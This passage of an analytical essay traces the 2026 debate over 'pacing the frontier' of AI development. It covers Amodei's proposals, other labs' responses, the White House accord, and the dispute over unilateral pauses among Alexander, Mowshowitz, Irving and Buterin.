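- Coordination among democracies: companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law stood in the way.
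- Global coordination: democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones, including China, while keeping their controls on chip exports.

Amodei wanted companies to take enough time to make their models safe, and evaluators to confirm that they had. He stressed that pacing did not mean halting training. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

The steps require very different things of a company. It can admit evaluators without anyone's permission, and doing so reduces its privacy but doesn't slow it down. Limits on progress would slow it down, and it would have to trust its rivals to accept the same limits. The Tribune's *Is Amodei's call for an AI pause self-serving* pointed out that American antitrust law might also treat such an agreement as collusion to restrict production. The writer also asked who would choose the evaluators, and objected to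 letting companies run the body that set their standards.

### Who accepted which step

Altman replied the same day. He agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access, according to Financial Express' *'We must slow the pace'*. Musk wrote that Amodei was right and reposted his own warning from 2023, but promised nothing. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted that neither man had endorsed the full plan.

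Altman's silence on the other two steps is weak evidence of his views on them. Amodei had committed Anthropic only to the first step, because no company can carry out the others alone, and Altman may have been matching that commitment.

Months earlier, in a January interview that Shapira replays in *Special Report*, a journalist had asked Demis Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if every other company and country would pause too. "I think so," he replied, adding that a slightly slower pace might be good but that coordination was hard. He later stepped down as head of Google DeepMind to work on governance, and The Tribune reports that he and his team were developing a public-private body to set safety standards. Such a body could help with Amodei's second step, although common standards do not necessarily slow anyone down.

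On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) described a voluntary agreement that covered internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) welcomed the accord for advocating steps similar to embedded evaluators across the industry. These measures include inspection but not pacing. An auditor can confirm that a company guards its models well without affecting how quickly it trains the next one. The chipmaker Nvidia, one of the six companies, could accept an auditor without selling fewer chips.

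Amodei also applauded the White House for setting up a hotline with China to report AI incidents. The hotline is a small part of his third step, since a government can report accidents to a rival while competing with it as hard as before.

Some politicians and campaigners wanted much more. Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI*, written by an opponent, says that Senator Bernie Sanders demanded in August that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta "pause AI development", and threatened Senate action if they did not. He and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez also proposed a bill to ban both the construction of additional AI computing power in the United States and related exports. PauseAI US, a campaign group, sought an international treaty to pause frontier development until it was safe to continue.

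These demands are easier to understand than "pacing", and they are incompatible with Amodei's plan, under which companies would keep building more capable models. The Free Beacon writer doubted that a treaty would work, because four more countries acquired nuclear weapons after the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty.

### The plan acquires numbers

Amodei's second essay, on 30 November, proposed five principles for a law that would cover only frontier companies. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes them. Companies would have to assess risks when they started training a frontier model or using it internally, and again when they released it. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine models, and regulators could block those that posed an unacceptable risk. Every frontier company would have to accept embedded evaluators.

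The last two principles concern speed. A company whose new model was much more capable than its predecessors would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next frontier models, except for safety work, and an agency could extend the wait. Regulators could also stop a company from training or deploying models above certain capability levels until its safety measures had improved to match. Amodei preferred this to a cap on computing power, such as the 15% cap Larsen and Dean had proposed, but he gave no figures for the capability levels.

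He therefore specified the waiting period fairly exactly and left open the capability levels, which are probably harder to settle. In Mowshowitz's *Being Against Handoverism*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak argues that people will lose control of AI on the current path. Mowshowitz notes that Barak's alternative needs a cap on the rate of progress that he does not know how to set.

Anthropic also slowed down a little on its own. It postponed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and said it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research meant to make later models more capable. Amodei presented these measures as experiments that the company might not continue.

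Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* raises the strong objection that nobody outside Anthropic could see the original date or will see the new one. Anthropic also decides what counts as safety work, which is exempt from the 14-day wait. In a prospectus filed on 26 October, the company had already told investors about a delay of more than a month, as a risk to its business. The blogger accepts that the company probably did move something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. But Anthropic kept releasing products, including two models ten days before its shares began trading.

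Embedded evaluators could in principle settle such doubts. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz called the commitment to admit them excellent, but wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were not giving evaluators the full access the companies had promised, partly to protect trade secrets. This is one critic's judgement, and Amodei says only that Anthropic has begun working with evaluators. If Mowshowitz is right, even the easiest step became harder once the companies had to decide how much access to give outsiders.

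The details also produced some new agreement. Amodei wanted a federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed, and to leave companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Mowshowitz, who criticised much of the essay, strongly agreed with him on both points. The July letter did not mention state laws, so nobody could have agreed or disagreed with Amodei about them by reading it. A law on these terms would also avoid the preemption clause that divided safety advocates over the federal draft in June.

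The table below shows what each company or its leader accepted. A dash means that no source cited here reports a position.

| | July letter | Slowing down | Evaluators with employee-like access | A compulsory waiting period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Endorsed | Amodei called for it | Promised | Amodei proposed 60 to 90 days |
| OpenAI | Endorsed | Altman agreed | Promised | – |
| Google DeepMind | Some employees signed | Hassabis was open to it in January, if others joined | – | – |
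| xAI | Conspicuously missing | Musk said Amodei was right | – | – |

Recorded support falls as the demands become more specific. But by the start of December, the other companies had known about the waiting period for only a few days, so the gaps in the last column may mean very little.

### Should one company stop alone?

Meanwhile, people who already feared AI were arguing about what its developers should do if nobody else slowed down. In "Against SURA", Scott Alexander criticised a position he called "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". By his definition, which Mowshowitz quotes, its supporters hold that companies worried about AI should stop developing it whatever their rivals do, that worried employees should resign whatever their job, and that worried countries should restrict AI whether or not others follow.

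Alexander does not oppose a pause. In March he had defended a mutual pause between the United States and China in Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a dialogue in which one speaker keeps wrongly insisting that the other wants America to stop alone. In the blog's *Open Thread 424* the same month, he described a protest demanding that companies promise to stop if all the others did. He called the request reasonable but said companies were unlikely to grant it.

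Alexander calls the attempt to win a global pause Plan A, and everything people might do without a pause Plan C. It would help Plan C if the leading companies took alignment (making AI systems act as people intend) seriously. He thinks Plan A is best but will probably fail. If the most careful companies have stopped and their most worried employees have left by the time it fails, less careful people will build the most powerful systems. He therefore wants people to work for Plan A without ruining Plan C.

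An invented example shows why people who share his goal might reject his advice. Suppose a global pause would certainly prevent a catastrophe and has a 10% chance of happening. Pressing companies to stop unilaterally would raise that chance to 15%, but would make catastrophe more likely if there were no pause. Someone who thinks careful companies have a 75% chance of avoiding catastrophe without a pause should oppose this pressure if it would lower the companies' chance by more than about 1.5 percentage points. Someone who puts the companies' chance at only 10% could accept a loss of about 5 points, which is more than half of that chance.

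Alexander and Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, want the same global pause and agree about how likely it is, but they choose opposite tactics because they disagree about how hard alignment is. Alexander put the overall risk of catastrophe at 25% and thought a really good version of Plan C had a better than 90% chance of working. Habryka told him it was "extremely wild" to expect one side to solve alignment with a lead of six to twelve months.

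### Three replies to Alexander

Mowshowitz answered that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone should stop unless they have a very good reason to continue. He rejected the excuse that somebody else would build it anyway. He was closer to Alexander on tactics. He agreed that Plan A is best but will probably fail, so many of the good outcomes would have to come from Plan C, and called this Alexander's strongest point. He thought the world as a whole should prepare for both plans, though not necessarily each person or group. He accepted that extreme versions of SURA could damage Plan C, but expected reasonable versions to help both plans, because people who quit a major company and explain why attract attention. He also disputed Alexander's claim that SURA had become the consensus among people worried about AI.

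In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026), the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving complained that Alexander had attacked the weakest form of a unilateral pause. Irving defended a version in which a company would stop its largest training runs, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume if its rivals did not follow. The company would lose some time, but it would keep its researchers and could compete again.

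Irving also thought Alexander had the game theory wrong. A company that promises to pause if others do must later judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals have really paused, and then act on that judgement. Irving doubted that companies would do this, though such a promise may seem easier to get than a commitment to pause first. A company that pauses first can define the pause in terms of its own teams and projects, then work with others to adapt the definition. This resembles Star and Griesemer's account of cooperation, since each company would begin with a version that suits its own work, and a common one would come later.

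Companies have already stopped briefly without waiting for rivals. Rodriguez, in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, notes that OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to tighten security after finding that its Astra model was extremely good at hacking. Anthropic's six-week delay is similar. These cases suggest that a limited pause is feasible, but Irving's argument also depends on other companies following, which neither case shows they would do. Rodriguez argues that competition makes every company unwilling to go first, even when all of them think a slowdown would make AI safer.

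Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objected to Plan C itself. *Contra Scott on SURA* (Buterin, 2026) describes it as a plan in which the careful companies race to build up a lead, pause among themselves when AI becomes really dangerous, make one system safe, and release it just before the others catch up. He thought this amounted to the nationalist case for racing, though it sounded more thoughtful, because both groups believe they are the good side and should therefore reach powerful AI first.

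Buterin prefers what he calls large-coalition thinking, in which people treat others, even opponents they are sure are wrong, as they would want everyone to treat one another. He thinks AI circles around San Francisco have moved towards small coalitions of people who trust only themselves. This matters for any attempt to define pacing, because any plan to slow down together has to specify who is included. He has sympathy for Chinese companies that publish their models, but under Plan C they are among the competitors that careful companies have to stay ahead of.

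### Disagreements about goals and about tactics

The critics had different proposals in mind. Alexander's SURA covered companies, employees and countries. Buterin described SURA as employees leaving and telling the media and governments why, while Irving concentrated on companies. Someone could accept Irving's temporary pause, tell alignment researchers to keep their jobs, and oppose a national ban without contradicting themselves.

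Much of the disagreement is therefore about tactics. Alexander wants a global pause, Irving wants one company's pause to spread to others, and Mowshowitz hopes that people who stop building AI will urge everyone else to stop. They mainly dispute whether stopping first makes a wider agreement more likely, and what the downsides are if no agreement follows.

Amodei disagrees with Alexander about the goal as well. He considers a pause undesirable because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would welcome an indefinite pause that included every relevant country and company. If he would, he and Alexander disagree mostly about what is feasible; otherwise, they want different futures and just happen to favour slower progress for now.

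Some people reject a pause of any kind. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, posted on LessWrong on 30 November, wolajacy (2026) argued that investment drives much of AI's progress and would be hard to revive once it stopped. A pause could then mean that nobody ever develops superintelligence, an outcome wolajacy considers worse than a moderate risk of extinction. Three weeks earlier, in *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026) had written almost the opposite, that there was little risk of AI development staying stopped for an extremely long time and that stopping dangerous AI soon mattered far more than avoiding too much regulation.

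Sabatier would probably have placed both kinds of dispute in the policy core, because even the tactical dispute depends on beliefs about how serious the problem is and what would solve it. If so, his theory predicts that these people will not stay allies for long once they have to take a position on a bill or treaty.

### What held and what did not

Membership is hard to judge because "pacing" had supporters but no organisation to leave. In the disputes described above, no signer of the July letter asked to remove their name. But the signers had asked only for tools, and Amodei's later proposals did not change the letter.

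Coordination was weak. Anthropic and OpenAI made matching promises about evaluators, which Sabatier would count as allies adjusting to each other without a joint plan. Relations between the two companies' leaders do not seem to have improved. Mowshowitz's essay on handing control to AI quotes an observer who heard "thinly veiled jabs" at Amodei in Altman's recent interviews. It also cites an Axios report that executives elsewhere were criticising the view, which they attributed to people at Anthropic, that humanity should surrender some decisions to superintelligent systems.

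The supporters' tactics conflicted most of all. Alexander wants people who care about alignment to remain at the leading companies, while supporters of SURA want them to resign, so each side's success undoes some of the other's work. The July letter attracted attention because its signers worked for the companies they wanted to be able to slow down, which would not have been true if they had already resigned. But a letter signed by people who remain may also reassure the public that somebody responsible is in charge.

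The shared phrase won the most support. Amodei used it as the title of both his essays, and Altman adopted it in his reply. Campaigners for a pause kept the word "pause", and an October interview with Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has a chapter headed "Pause AI vs. 'Pacing the Frontier'" (Shapira, in *Holly Elmore Picks a FIGHT With Eliezer Yudkowsky!?*). Altman and Musk could both endorse the phrase within a day, and doing so committed them to almost nothing, so support for it is a poor guide to how many people would accept a limit on speed.

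### Incidents that pulled the other way

Alarming events were raising support for slower progress during the same months, which could have hidden any loss of support caused by the plans. The break-in at Hugging Face became public before the employees published their letter, and Mowshowitz wrote that the break-in should change people's views about whether to intervene soon. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in early September, days before Amodei's first essay. The Tribune attributes the new mood partly to high-profile resignations, including that of an Anthropic engineer, apparently Coxon, who put the chance of human extinction from AI by the end of the decade above 10%.

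These events help explain why Altman agreed with Amodei at all. They explain less convincingly why he promised only evaluators, since a frightening incident should also make limits on speed more attractive. His choice probably depended more on what a company would give up by taking each step and whether it could take that step alone.

Coxon's resignation is also some evidence against Alexander, because it suggests that people who leave can raise awareness, as Mowshowitz and Buterin would expect. But it is a single case and came a few weeks after a widely reported attack, so it is unclear how much the resignation itself contributed. It also isn't evidence about the harm that worries Alexander, which would appear only later, if a company made worse decisions without the people who had left.

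The argument over working for AI companies is older than the plans for pacing. In June, before the letter or either essay appeared, Elmore told an interviewer, "You don't get to be serious about safety and work at Anthropic" (Shapira, in *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom "Enablers" Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*). Amodei's proposals could not have started the argument, but he may have made it worse by calling for slower progress while his company prepared to train its next model.
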